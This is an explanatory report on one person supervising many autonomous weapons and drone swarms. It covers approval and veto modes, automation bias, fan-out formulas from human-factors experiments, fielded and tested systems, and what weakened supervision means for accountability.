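# One Commander Supervising Many Autonomous Weapons: Lost Context, Reliance on the Machine, and Accountability

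## What it means for one person to supervise several weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces are testing and fielding systems in which one person directs several or many such weapons at once. A common worry is that a person in charge of many weapons knows less about each target than a person in charge of one, and so relies more on the machines.

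In a hypothetical case, an operator sits in a vehicle outside an enemy-held town. Twelve loitering munitions, small drones that each carry a warhead, circle above the town until they dive on a target or run out of power. Her screen shows a map with twelve numbered tracks, one enlarged video feed and a column of proposed targets. Each proposal has a small picture, a label such as "rocket launcher, 91%", and a countdown clock. A major at brigade headquarters has ordered the attack and limited it to rocket launchers in this town during the next ninety minutes. While the operator studies the vehicle that munition 4 has found, munitions 9 and 11 add two more proposals to the column.

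Real attacks have come fairly close to this. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The drones' manufacturer said AI had identified the targets.

### Operator and commander

The woman at the screen is the operator, who tasks the munitions, monitors them and can stop them. The major is the commander, who has authority over the attack. In a small unit one person may be both. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let "commanders and operators" exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The distinction between the roles matters because the major knows why the launchers are worth attacking and what else is happening in the sector,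 while the operator sees the street.

The people who designed the software also share in the decision. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) compares two American air-defence systems. Commanders using the naval Aegis system write a doctrine for each mission that limits how the system may operate, and someone has to insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose among several pre-programmed modes on a display. On one reading the paper cites, an Aegis engagement reflects the commander's intent, while a Patriot engagement mostly reflects that of the system's designers and testers.

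The operator and the major exercise supervisory control, which means they set goals for machines and monitor them rather than steer them. Under direct control, the operator would fly munition 4 herself and could do little else. Verbruggen reports that supervisory control demands less intensive attention and gives more awareness of the surroundings, which is why one person can handle several machines. However, supervisors can get bored and their attention can drift. When something goes wrong, the operator also has to work out what state the machine is in before she can usefully take over, and she may not have time.

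### Approval mode and veto mode

The clock beside each proposed attack has a different meaning in approval mode and veto mode, though the screen may look identical in both. In approval mode, a munition attacks only after a person consents, so it keeps circling if the clock runs out first. In veto mode, it dives when the clock runs out unless a person has stopped it.

Much of the literature calls these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches them roughly to two categories in the Pentagon's directive, semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised autonomous weapons. In veto mode the twelve munitions count as autonomous weapons, because the directive's definition includes weapons that an operator can override. In approval mode they count as semi-autonomous. Anduril, an American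 arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. A change in procedure or orders can therefore change a weapon's category even when the hardware stays the same.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

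An operator can also approve a group of targets at once. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of tank does not count as such a group, and by the same reasoning neither does the major's "rocket launchers only". If the munitions chose among all the launchers in town on that instruction alone, they would be acting as autonomous weapons. Even a particular formation can be hard to define. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm against tanks a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers hunting each of them.

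In a similar case, a drone strike killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, Russian operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then selected the specific object to hit, apparently propane tanks.

### Knowing the target and trusting the label

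Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who has it for one munition might see a truck carrying a long tube, realise that the tube is a drainage pipe, and expect the driver to come back out of a bakery. With twelve munitions in the air, she may have this awareness for only one and see the rest as dots on a map.

Context is the evidence around a possible target that bears on whether attacking it is lawful and wise. Suppose munition 9 correctly identifies a launcher. That label leaves out that the launcher stands against the wall of a clinic, or that a bus is about to pull up beside it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the parties to a conflict must do more than identify a target before attacking. They must also avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take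 feasible precautions to protect them. The same article notes that a person who operates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. An operator who does not know where the weapon will strike cannot check that street for a bus.

Reliance means acting on the machine's output, whether or not that is justified. The term has to be neutral because relying on the machine can prevent errors. If the software recognises launchers in a shaky thermal image better than the operator does, relying on it may save the truck driver's life. Trusting a machine too little also causes errors in combat.

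A person relying on a machine shows automation bias when she follows its advice instead of weighing the available evidence, including evidence against it. For example, the operator approves the strike on the truck although the pipe is clearly visible in the video. Complacency is checking a machine less often than its error rate warrants. Suppose the software mislabels one vehicle in ten, and the operator has stopped opening the feeds because the last eight proposals were correct. Software with that error rate would get eight in a row right about 43% of the time, so the run is very weak evidence that she can safely stop checking. The two failings overlap, and some psychologists would merge them. The difference still matters to someone investigating a wrong strike, because with automation bias the operator had the contrary evidence in front of her, while with complacency she never looked.

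### Three ways to direct twelve munitions

"One operator, twelve munitions" can describe quite different machinery, depending on who or what divides up the work.

In the simplest version, the operator tasks each weapon individually. She draws one search area for munition 4 and another for munition 5, and the munitions exchange no information with one another. If munition 8 films the far side of a building that munition 4 is about to hit, she has to combine the two views herself. Verbruggen would call an attack by twelve such weapons a proto-swarm at most, because communication and coordination within the group define a swarm.

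In a centrally planned group, the operator gives a planning program the town and the type of target. The program divides the town into sectors, assigns the munitions and sends munition 7 to cover the gap when munition 3 drops out. Larger groups may have layers of leaders, each of which passes tasks to the units below it. These groups find good-enough solutions quickly, and their behaviour is easier to plan in advance than that of a leaderless swarm. But they distribute commands slowly, and losing the leader badly disrupts them. Many roboticists would not call them swarms, though policy writers usually do.

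A decentralised swarm has no central planner. The operator broadcasts an instruction to the whole group, and the munitions divide the work among themselves by voting, by auction, or by each responding to its neighbours, as birds in a flock do. Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli argue in *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that directly controlling individual units would be counterproductive and most likely impossible, and that human involvement has to focus increasingly on the swarm as a whole.

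Only the individual drones in a swarm physically exist, and Verbruggen concludes that nobody can command the swarm as a whole. The operator can switch the drones to another pre-programmed pattern of behaviour or change a parameter, such as the minimum distance between them. She can also take over one drone and let the others respond to it, or place virtual markers that attract or repel the drones. The group's behaviour then changes indirectly and after a delay. Timing matters because repeated orders to regroup can further break up a swarm that has already partly broken up, and sometimes the operator does best to leave it alone.

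A rough calculation shows why a swarm of twelve munitions is difficult to follow. Suppose each munition is always in one of four conditions: searching, tracking, attacking or out of contact. If the munitions operate independently, the operator has twelve facts to keep up to date. If each one's behaviour depends on the others, the operator has to follow the combination of conditions, and there are 4<sup>12</sup> possible combinations, or nearly 17 million. Each additional munition multiplies that number by four, which engineers call state space explosion. A good display can group the combinations into something readable, but the operator then relies on the grouping.

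All three arrangements differ from software that only recommends targets. Such software searches drone footage or intercepted signals and produces a list. A person then decides whether to attack, and a separate weapon carries out the attack. If everyone ignores the list, no attack happens. Approval mode feels much the same to the operator, who sees a proposal and accepts or rejects it, so experiments on people using decision aids are reasonably good evidence about this mode. They are weaker evidence about veto mode, where the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it, and weaker still about a swarm that has divided up the targets before the operator sees any proposal.

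### The claim as a chain

The worry about numbers breaks down into four links:

1. The more machines one person supervises, the less attention each machine gets.
2. Less attention, together with narrower data links, means that less context reaches the person.
3. A person with less context relies more on the machine's judgement.
4. More reliance weakens accountability for what the machine attacks.

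Adding munitions can leave an operator less attention for each, but how many she can direct before neglecting some (the fan-out) also depends on the task. A minute shared equally among twelve munitions gives each five seconds, less the time she loses in switching. But a munition circling over empty fields needs almost none of her time, and a swarm that takes one instruction for the whole group may not divide her attention twelve ways.

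Twelve live video streams take roughly twelve times the capacity of one. When the radio link cannot carry them, the operator gets coarser, later or fewer pictures. Passing the information through a lead drone saves capacity but adds delay. But twelve cameras cover more of a town than one does. Munition 8 might show the entrance to the clinic, which munition 4 could not film from its position. The additional machine then adds context, provided that the picture reaches someone who has time to look at it.

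Whether missing context leads an operator to rely on the machine depends heavily on the mode. In approval mode, a weapon attacks only if she consents, so an operator who cannot see enough may simply refuse and lose the target. The claim that she will defer to the machine instead is psychological and could turn out false. In veto mode, the weapon attacks unless she stops it, and an operator who knows nothing about a given munition has no particular reason to stop it. The link between missing context and reliance is therefore nearly built into this mode.

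"Weakens accountability" covers two outcomes. Nobody may be held responsible for a wrong strike, because nobody knew enough to have chosen it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) counts knowledge and reasonable foresight of the consequences among the basic conditions of moral responsibility, and treats many autonomous systems running in parallel as a separate responsibility problem. Alternatively, the operator may be held responsible despite having barely been able to control the weapons. Verbruggen expects operators to be in that position and questions whether it is just. Both outcomes seem less likely if responsibility rests on an earlier choice, here the major's decision to send twelve munitions over a town for ninety minutes. Devitt argues similarly, shifting the emphasis from control to command, which can establish responsibility without constant direct control. The legal duties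 of the operator and the major are a separate question.

Any of the four links could be false even if the others are true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should give the whole chain a 41% chance. Even if a link is false, one person may still be unable to supervise many weapons safely, because control can also fail for reasons unrelated to a distracted operator. Verbruggen explains that engineers can verify every drone in a decentralised swarm and still be unable to infer how the group will behave. Some researchers doubt that an operator could reliably call off such a swarm once it began to do something dangerous.

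## Systems that put many weapons under one person

The groups of weapons reported under one person in combat are still small. The clearest case is a group of three drones. Ten drones struck together in one reported attack, but nobody directed them after launch. Larger figures, up to 96, come from company tests and Chinese state television.

The ratio of weapons to people is also, by itself, a poor measure of how many decisions the operator must make. Sending ten munitions at one confirmed target takes one decision, while sending three drones at three separate targets takes three.

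Most drones are far from either arrangement. They need at least one trained operator each for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Even the smallest can take up to six people, including those who maintain it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article republished from The Economist.

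### Small groups in combat

Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, handles communications, navigation and route planning for FPV drones, small attack drones that a pilot normally flies through a live video feed. The drones fly themselves to a set area and orbit there, in radio contact with one another. The operator identifies the targets and tells the drones when to strike. MEXC's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, a reposted news article, describes one operator controlling several drones at once and hitting targets in quick succession.

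The operator has to find the targets as well as order the strikes. A waiting Pasika drone is more like a round of ammunition than another camera to watch, so adding drones need not reduce the attention each target gets, at least while targets appear slowly, which they don't always do. A Ukrainian National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud said Pasika had stopped massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones. This is one user's account, without figures. An operator would have the least time to look at each target during such assaults.

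Swarmer, another Ukrainian firm, automates more of the attack. The Straits Times reports that one operator finds a target with a scout drone, and two bomber drones then attack it automatically. The first reported success came in September 2025. Swarmer says it has since tested swarms of up to 25 drones, though one person may not have controlled them all.

Before either company used a group of drones in war, Israel's military used a swarm in Gaza in 2021 to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, though it is unclear how those drones communicated.

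### Tests and demonstrations

In January 2026 the Pentagon released video of a live-fire test at an American range. One soldier supervised three small attack drones as they struck separate targets, according to the Polish technology site Chip.pl. The soldier selected the targets, and the software carried out the attacks. Each drone ran that software, Nemyx, made by the American company Auterion, which lets the drones share information and attack targets in order of priority. If the group loses one drone, another takes over its target.

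Chip.pl calls this probably the first documented lethal attack by several drones under one person. Swarmer's reported success came four months earlier, so the claim may be true only of attacks with published footage.

Attacking targets in priority order is an old technique. In a salvo of Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles, which entered service more than 20 years ago, the first missile attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next most important, and so on. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours so that they can recognise one another and keep to a similar order. If one V2U loses sight of the drone ahead of it, it may attack out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same. An operator who had approved the original order might not notice the change before the drones hit something.

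A Nemyx drone that loses contact with its operator continues its task. This makes a group of the drones hard to jam, but it also means the operator cannot call off an attack after the link fails, even if a bus pulls up beside the target she chose.

Lorenz Meier, chief executive of Auterion, which sells the system, took the use of live warheads as a sign of historic trust in it. Auterion has also flown drones from three manufacturers as a single swarm. In The Droning Company's *Auterion Performs World's First Multi-Manufacturer Swarm Strike*, Meier says of such attacks that "software has to do the heavy lifting, while humans make the decisions". But Nemyx assigns drones to targets and sets when each one attacks, so humans don't make all the decisions. After the January test, Auterion expected the first combat use in Ukraine within months. The Straits Times reported that the capability may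 already be in use there.

The Russian state arms group Rostec claims a higher ratio of weapons to operators, with a simpler decision for the operator. Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công*, a Vietnamese report on the company's announcement, describes a test with one operator and ten loitering munitions. One munition finds a target and sends its coordinates to the others. The operator confirms the target, and the group attacks together. A neural network recognises targets and divides up the work, including setting the order of attack and choosing a drone to record the result.

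This is effectively approval mode with one approval covering the whole group, so a wrong confirmation sends all ten munitions at the wrong target.

A smaller Russian maker, Kaysant, told the news agency TASS that one operator can fly five of its Artemida-10 FPV drones at once, without switching between them. www1.ru's *A swarm of five FPV drones per operator* (2026) also gives a figure of 240 platforms per console, but the claim of simultaneous flight covers only five. Combat trials had not yet taken place.

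China's Atlas has the largest advertised ratio of weapons to operators. State broadcaster CCTV showed it in March 2026 and compared it to one person flying 100 kites on a single string. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, each launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and one command vehicle can manage up to 96, or two full launchers. In the footage, Atlas reportedly autonomously identified the command vehicle among three similar-looking targets, then launched drones at it.

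If the footage is accurate, the software made a judgement that Pasika leaves to the operator. It is unclear whether the person in the command vehicle approved the target, watched with a veto, or only started the sequence. All the information about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts, and nobody has independently verified it. The figure of 96, even if accurate, is the capacity of a command vehicle and doesn't show how many attacks one person can judge.

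The American research agency DARPA tested large swarms in its earlier OFFSET field trials. In October 2026, it demonstrated a more restrained arrangement at Fort Knox. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an operator sending four ground robots to search an area after a tip about a simulated enemy. One robot scouted ahead while three waited behind. The robots moved and detected targets on their own, but a person had to approve any engagement, and the rocket they fired was simulated. DARPA planned further tests with soldiers in December.

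### The Pentagon's control software

Most of these systems tie an operator to one company's software or one type of drone. The Pentagon wants software that works across them, which it calls the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, to direct aircraft, ground vehicles and other machines that were not built to work together. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit opened a competition to develop it, with up to $100 million in awards (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The winning software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for the machines.

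The major in the earlier example might then type, "Destroy the rocket launchers in the town within ninety minutes, and keep clear of the clinic." The software would have to decide how many metres "clear" means, which munition searches where, and what to do if a launcher is parked beside the clinic. An operator who uses menus has to settle some of those questions herself, but if she types a plain-language order, she may find out how the software settled them only by reading its plan closely.

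Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, a co-sponsor of the competition, said the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". He also wanted faster attacks, but the two aims conflict whenever the human takes longer to understand a plan than the system takes to carry it out.

Scout AI (2026), an American company, published a demonstration of such software in February. The commander states an objective, the software drafts a plan, and the commander approves it. The software then assigns tasks to a ground vehicle and several drones. When one drone identifies the target vehicle, it redirects the others and sets the order of the next actions itself, with a person supervising. The commander therefore approves the plan before the system has found the target. If later strikes need no second approval, the person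 is supervising in veto mode.

The Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which is based on the department's release, does not specify how many vehicles each operator would control or who would approve an attack. The department will publish results when the competition ends. Evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether the software reduced operator workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Lower workload is welcome, but it is weak evidence of good supervision because an operator who has stopped checking targets also has less to do.

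### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The attack near Bakhmut is the most extreme case, because human supervision ended at launch. People chose an area and sent ten drones into it, and the drones attacked what they found there. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". No one approved individual targets or could stop an attack.

The humans therefore contributed only before launch. Such an attack could spare civilians only if whoever chose the area knew that none were in it and that none would arrive while the drones were searching. The number of drones hardly affects how much attention the operator needs here, because she has nothing to do after launch.

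The published evidence is thin and consists mainly of the maker's own description, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites in an opinion piece arguing for a treaty, written shortly before the November 2026 talks in Geneva. He believes these were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The attack still looks exceptional. Full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, and most systems keep an operator who approves attacks or can override them.

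### Why armed forces want higher ratios

Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Russia targets its drone operators. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in one week, according to The Cipher Brief. Ukrainian frontline units have 50–60% of their authorised strength, and some have as little as 30%. The United States has a milder shortage. Brett Velicovich, who heads the American drone maker Powerus, says in ITnews' *Українська компанія допоможе Пентагону створити технологію управління роєм FPV* that the US military would not have enough operators without swarm technology. His company has partnered with Swarmer, so he has a commercial interest in swarm technology.

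Assigning more drones to each operator is only a partial answer. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them even if each still flew only one. Software that lets one pilot direct three drones saves at most two pilots, and somebody still has to prepare and launch all three drones.

Massed attack is a stronger reason for assigning more drones to each person. A one-way attack drone can cost as little as $400, and the $2.8 billion Ukraine set aside in 2025 to buy them would cover seven million at that price. One pilot can use many drones one after another, but cannot put ten over the same road at once. Simultaneous arrival matters against an infantry assault or an air defence system that can only fire at a few targets at a time. Atlas's promoters advertise such saturation attacks, with waves of drones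 from several directions.

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. In a large raid, waiting for approval each time could lead to more deaths than it prevented. This argument for skipping approval is much weaker for attacks on people, where a false identification can kill a civilian.

A large drone attack does not require one person to control every drone, however. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes in March 2026 that used 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, and hundreds of separate crews could in principle have flown them. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that larger groups need are hard to scale up.

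Jamming also raises the number of weapons per person, but less directly. If the enemy cuts the control link, a drone that depends on its pilot misses or crashes, so makers add software that can navigate and finish the attack alone. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis found that the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator. Software that can finish an attack alone frees the pilot to launch another drone, but it also lets the attack continue when nobody can see or stop it.

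Most of the figures below trace back to a manufacturer or a government with an interest in the system.

| System | Weapons per person | What the person decides | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Combat use** | | | | |
| Pasika | Several | Each target and when to strike | In use in Ukraine | The Straits Times; MEXC |
| Swarmer | 3 (one scout, two bombers) | Finds the target with the scout | First success reported in September 2025 | The Straits Times |
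| Drones near Bakhmut | About 10 | Area and launch; nothing afterwards | One reported attack, about 2024 | Manufacturer, cited by Castellanos-Jankiewicz |
| **Tests and development** | | | | |
| Nemyx | 3 | Selects targets | Live-fire test; combat use possible but unconfirmed | Chip.pl; The Straits Times |
| Larger Swarmer groups | Unclear (up to 25 drones in total) | Unclear | Company tests | Swarmer, cited by The Straits Times |
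| Rostec munitions | 10 | Confirms the target for the group | Company test | Rostec, cited by Soha |
| Artemida-10 | 5 | Unclear | Company test; combat trials planned | Kaysant, cited by www1.ru |
| Atlas | Up to 96 | Unclear | State television footage, March 2026 | CCTV, cited by SlashGear |
| DARPA ground robots | 4 | Approves every engagement | Demonstration with simulated fire, October 2026 | DARPA, cited by Tom's Hardware |
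| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | No figure | Aims, limits, timing and priorities; approval of attacks unclear | In development; results pending | Defense Innovation Unit; Newsroom America |

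## How many machines one person can attend to

An operator may be able to look after three munitions or ninety-six, depending mainly on how often each one needs her attention and how long she then spends on it. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah combined these two quantities into a formula. Other researchers have since put people in charge of four aircraft, sixteen missiles or a hundred robots. The people in these studies had different tasks, which explains why the results appear to contradict each other.

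### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines neglect time (NT) as how long a machine can go unattended before its performance drops below a level the user considers acceptable. Their simplest example is a robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stands still until it gets a new direction. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user needs to bring the machine's performance back up, including the time spent working out what is wrong.

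Suppose a munition over the town searches acceptably for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. The full cycle lasts 200 seconds and takes up a tenth of her time, so ten such munitions would keep her completely busy. In general, each machine takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of her time, and fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

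With the times above, that gives 180/20 + 1 = 10. Nine munitions run unattended while she deals with the tenth.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, explain how to measure the quantities in the formula. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect times to work out when a robot's autonomy frees its user to manage other robots. A more direct way to find the fan-out is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving, but this takes many trials.

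The operator is unlikely to manage all ten munitions in practice. She would have to work without a pause, and each munition would have to require attention just as she finished with the previous one. Olsen and Goodrich also expect each interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the user has to remember what each one is doing.

The answer also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A munition that is still flying its search pattern after three minutes has performed acceptably as an aircraft. But if the operator also has to know whether a bus has pulled up beside the launcher, she may need to look again every 20 seconds, for 20 seconds each time, which reduces her fan-out to 2. Her fan-out rises if she spends less time on each interaction, even if she does so carelessly. If she glances at each munition for five seconds every three minutes, the formula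 gives a fan-out of 37.

### Waiting for the operator

The original formula leaves out the time a machine spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two such delays. A drone may have to queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs anything. They add both delays to the interaction time as waiting time (WT):

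fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each interaction involves 25 seconds of waiting, the operator's limit falls from ten munitions to 180/45 + 1 = 5, even though the munitions are just as capable.

One difficulty with this version is that waiting time depends on the number of machines. Queues are shorter with five munitions than with ten, so a waiting time measured with ten may make the limit look too low. Cummings and Mitchell meant the formula to set an upper limit, not to predict exactly how many vehicles one person could control.

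The delays come from a simulator experiment with 12 people, most of whom had flown aircraft but none of whom had operated drones in service. Each person supervised four armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Everyone did one half-hour session with 7 events that forced a change of plan and another with 13. The participants were split into four groups of three, each with different software. One group had a table of times and another had a coloured timeline. A third had the timeline plus warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The fourth worked in veto mode, with 30 seconds to stop the software from arming or firing a weapon.

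When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the calculation for the busier session, the predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Operators forgot to fire at a target, left a drone circling for no reason, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

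Predicted capacity fell by 36% even in veto mode, where the software did most of the routine work. The group with the extra suggestions struggled instead because they tried to perfect the schedule whenever they had a spare moment and lost track of what the drones needed. The comparison between types of software is tentative because each group had only three people. The finding about unnoticed needs is more convincing, because it held in both sessions and the mix of delays did not differ significantly between the groups.

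Waiting time is still an incomplete measure of what can go wrong with an armed drone. In veto mode, a drone about to fire at the wrong vehicle adds at most 30 seconds of waiting, because after that it fires. The formula therefore counts this error as a shorter delay than a drone circling harmlessly for five minutes.

The average delay can also be much shorter than the wait when many machines need help at once. Even after a quiet hour, if jamming disrupts ten munitions at the same time and each needs 20 seconds of help, the last one waits three minutes.

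### Tests with missiles and aircraft

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had already tested larger numbers, using simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles that an operator could redirect to new targets in flight. Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and new targets arrived every two or four minutes, depending on the condition. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

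The drop appeared at both speeds, which suggests that the number of missiles mattered apart from how fast new work arrived. The missiles also flew and navigated themselves, so the operators weren't struggling to pilot them. These results support the first link in the chain fairly directly, at least between 12 and 16 missiles. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft, according to the same account.

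Other experiments produced lower limits. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine sets of simulator results. The most that one person could handle effectively ranged from one drone to twelve missiles. When people had some help with navigation and approved mission decisions, the limit was four or five. The review associates the higher limits, eight to twelve, with veto mode, in which the machine carries out navigation or mission decisions unless the person rejects them.

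The review's table classes the twelve-missile study as approval mode for mission decisions, with navigation fully automatic, so an operator may not have to give up approving attacks to direct a dozen weapons. Automating the flying may free enough of her time to do both. Comparisons between the studies are rough, because "control" meant different things in different studies and expert observers generally judged whether performance was good enough.

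*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) shows that the number of aircraft one person can control depends on what control involves. The study tested experienced military drone operators in a mock control room. After the researchers redesigned the displays, one operator could monitor the technical health of up to 15 aircraft, checking things like engines and communications. One operator could manage the missions and payloads of only three. Someone monitoring the health of 15 munitions could therefore know that every engine was running normally without knowing what was on the ground below.

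Teams generally did better than one person with the same number of vehicles. A single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because a team then had to spend time coordinating.

In *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, a U.S. Naval Postgraduate School study, McGuire and Monarrez (2021) tested how operators handled emergencies with four simulated ScanEagles, which are small surveillance aircraft. In one scenario, all four had engine failures. In another, two had engine failures while the other two climbed out of control, so the operator had to decide which emergency to handle first.

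In McGuire and Monarrez's study, five of the six operators violated airspace limits when managing more than one aircraft. There was also a collision, and operators misdiagnosed some faults and missed others. They said they struggled to avoid tunnel vision while handling an emergency. Their pupils widened when they managed more than one aircraft, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort. The researchers concluded that ScanEagle operators were not yet ready to control several aircraft each.

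Six people is a small sample, and the scenarios were deliberately harsh. One person might be able to manage four ScanEagles that are working properly on a quiet patrol. But emergencies in war tend to happen together because an enemy is causing them, so the harsh scenarios are more relevant to armed drones.

### One person and a hundred robots

Results from DARPA's OFFSET trials seem to contradict all this. The final trial took place in November 2021 at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, an American army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

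The swarm combined small drones and ground robots, and some missions added simulated vehicles. The team called the person in charge the swarm commander, but in this report's terms that person was an operator. The operator worked in a command post, out of sight of the swarm, and wore a virtual reality headset that showed the site as a three-dimensional model on a table. Colleagues had prepared a mission plan with several phases. The operator started each phase and then added orders as information came in, for example to inspect a particular building.

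Software usually chose which robots would carry out an order, based on their equipment and how close they were. The robots planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries could hand their tasks to others. The commander could pick out individual robots but typically directed groups.

Directing robots in groups largely explains the difference from the earlier experiments, because each order reaches more robots without the person having to be more attentive. If one 20-second order keeps a group of ten robots busy for 180 seconds, the fan-out formula allows ten groups, or a hundred robots.

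Adams and her team estimated workload every five seconds, using an algorithm that combined measures including heart rate, posture, speech and background noise. It classified 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The commanders frequently crossed the overload threshold, but Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that this lasted only a few minutes at a time. They still completed their missions, often in difficult weather.

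The results are impressive, but they come from only two commanders. Both had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. A newly trained soldier might find the same job much harder.

The workload estimates could also be quite inaccurate. The algorithm took visual workload from a model instead of measuring it, even though the job consists largely of looking at things. The team had trained the algorithm on a different task, supervising a single simulated aircraft.

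The commander also had help. Other people changed the batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones the simulated enemy had disabled. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different OFFSET team, which divided the human work into five roles. Its swarm commander set objectives and changed the plan but did not directly command the swarm. A separate operator did that, and an engineer was responsible for the swarm's health.

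Discussing delivery drones in an Oregon State University release, Adams called the work a first step towards the data that large-scale use would require, and said it was not a final solution.

### Tolerable workload and knowledge of the target

The OFFSET organisers put printed tags, similar to QR codes, on buildings and boxes around the site. Each tag stood for something such as a hostile person, a non-combatant or an explosive device. When a robot's camera read a tag, the software looked up its meaning in a table, so the robots did not have to recognise real fighters or weapons.

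Tags are a sensible shortcut for testing whether a swarm can move around a town and carry out orders. But a correctly read tag left no doubt about what the robot had found, so the commander never had to look at a blurred picture and decide whether a man was carrying a rocket launcher or a drainage pipe. The trials are therefore good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred robots, but almost no evidence about whether that person could judge as many possible targets.

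The low workload figures can't fill this gap. Suppose a swarm proposes a target every 30 seconds and a proper check takes a minute. An operator who checks properly falls behind by one target every minute. If she spends 15 seconds on each proposal instead, she keeps up and has half her time free. Her workload would measure as low, even though she skipped three-quarters of each check.

A recent experiment suggests that people can also miss more without feeling busier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people online seven-second clips of swarms of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and afterwards the viewer reported its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7.

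When the swarm grew or shrank by only two drones from one clip to the next, people's accuracy hardly changed, but their reported workload did, and it tended to stay high after the swarm shrank. When the swarm suddenly grew by eight or twelve drones, people were less accurate than when the previous clip had shown a swarm of the same size, but they reported about the same workload. An operator whose screen suddenly fills with munitions from another unit might likewise start missing things without feeling more burdened.

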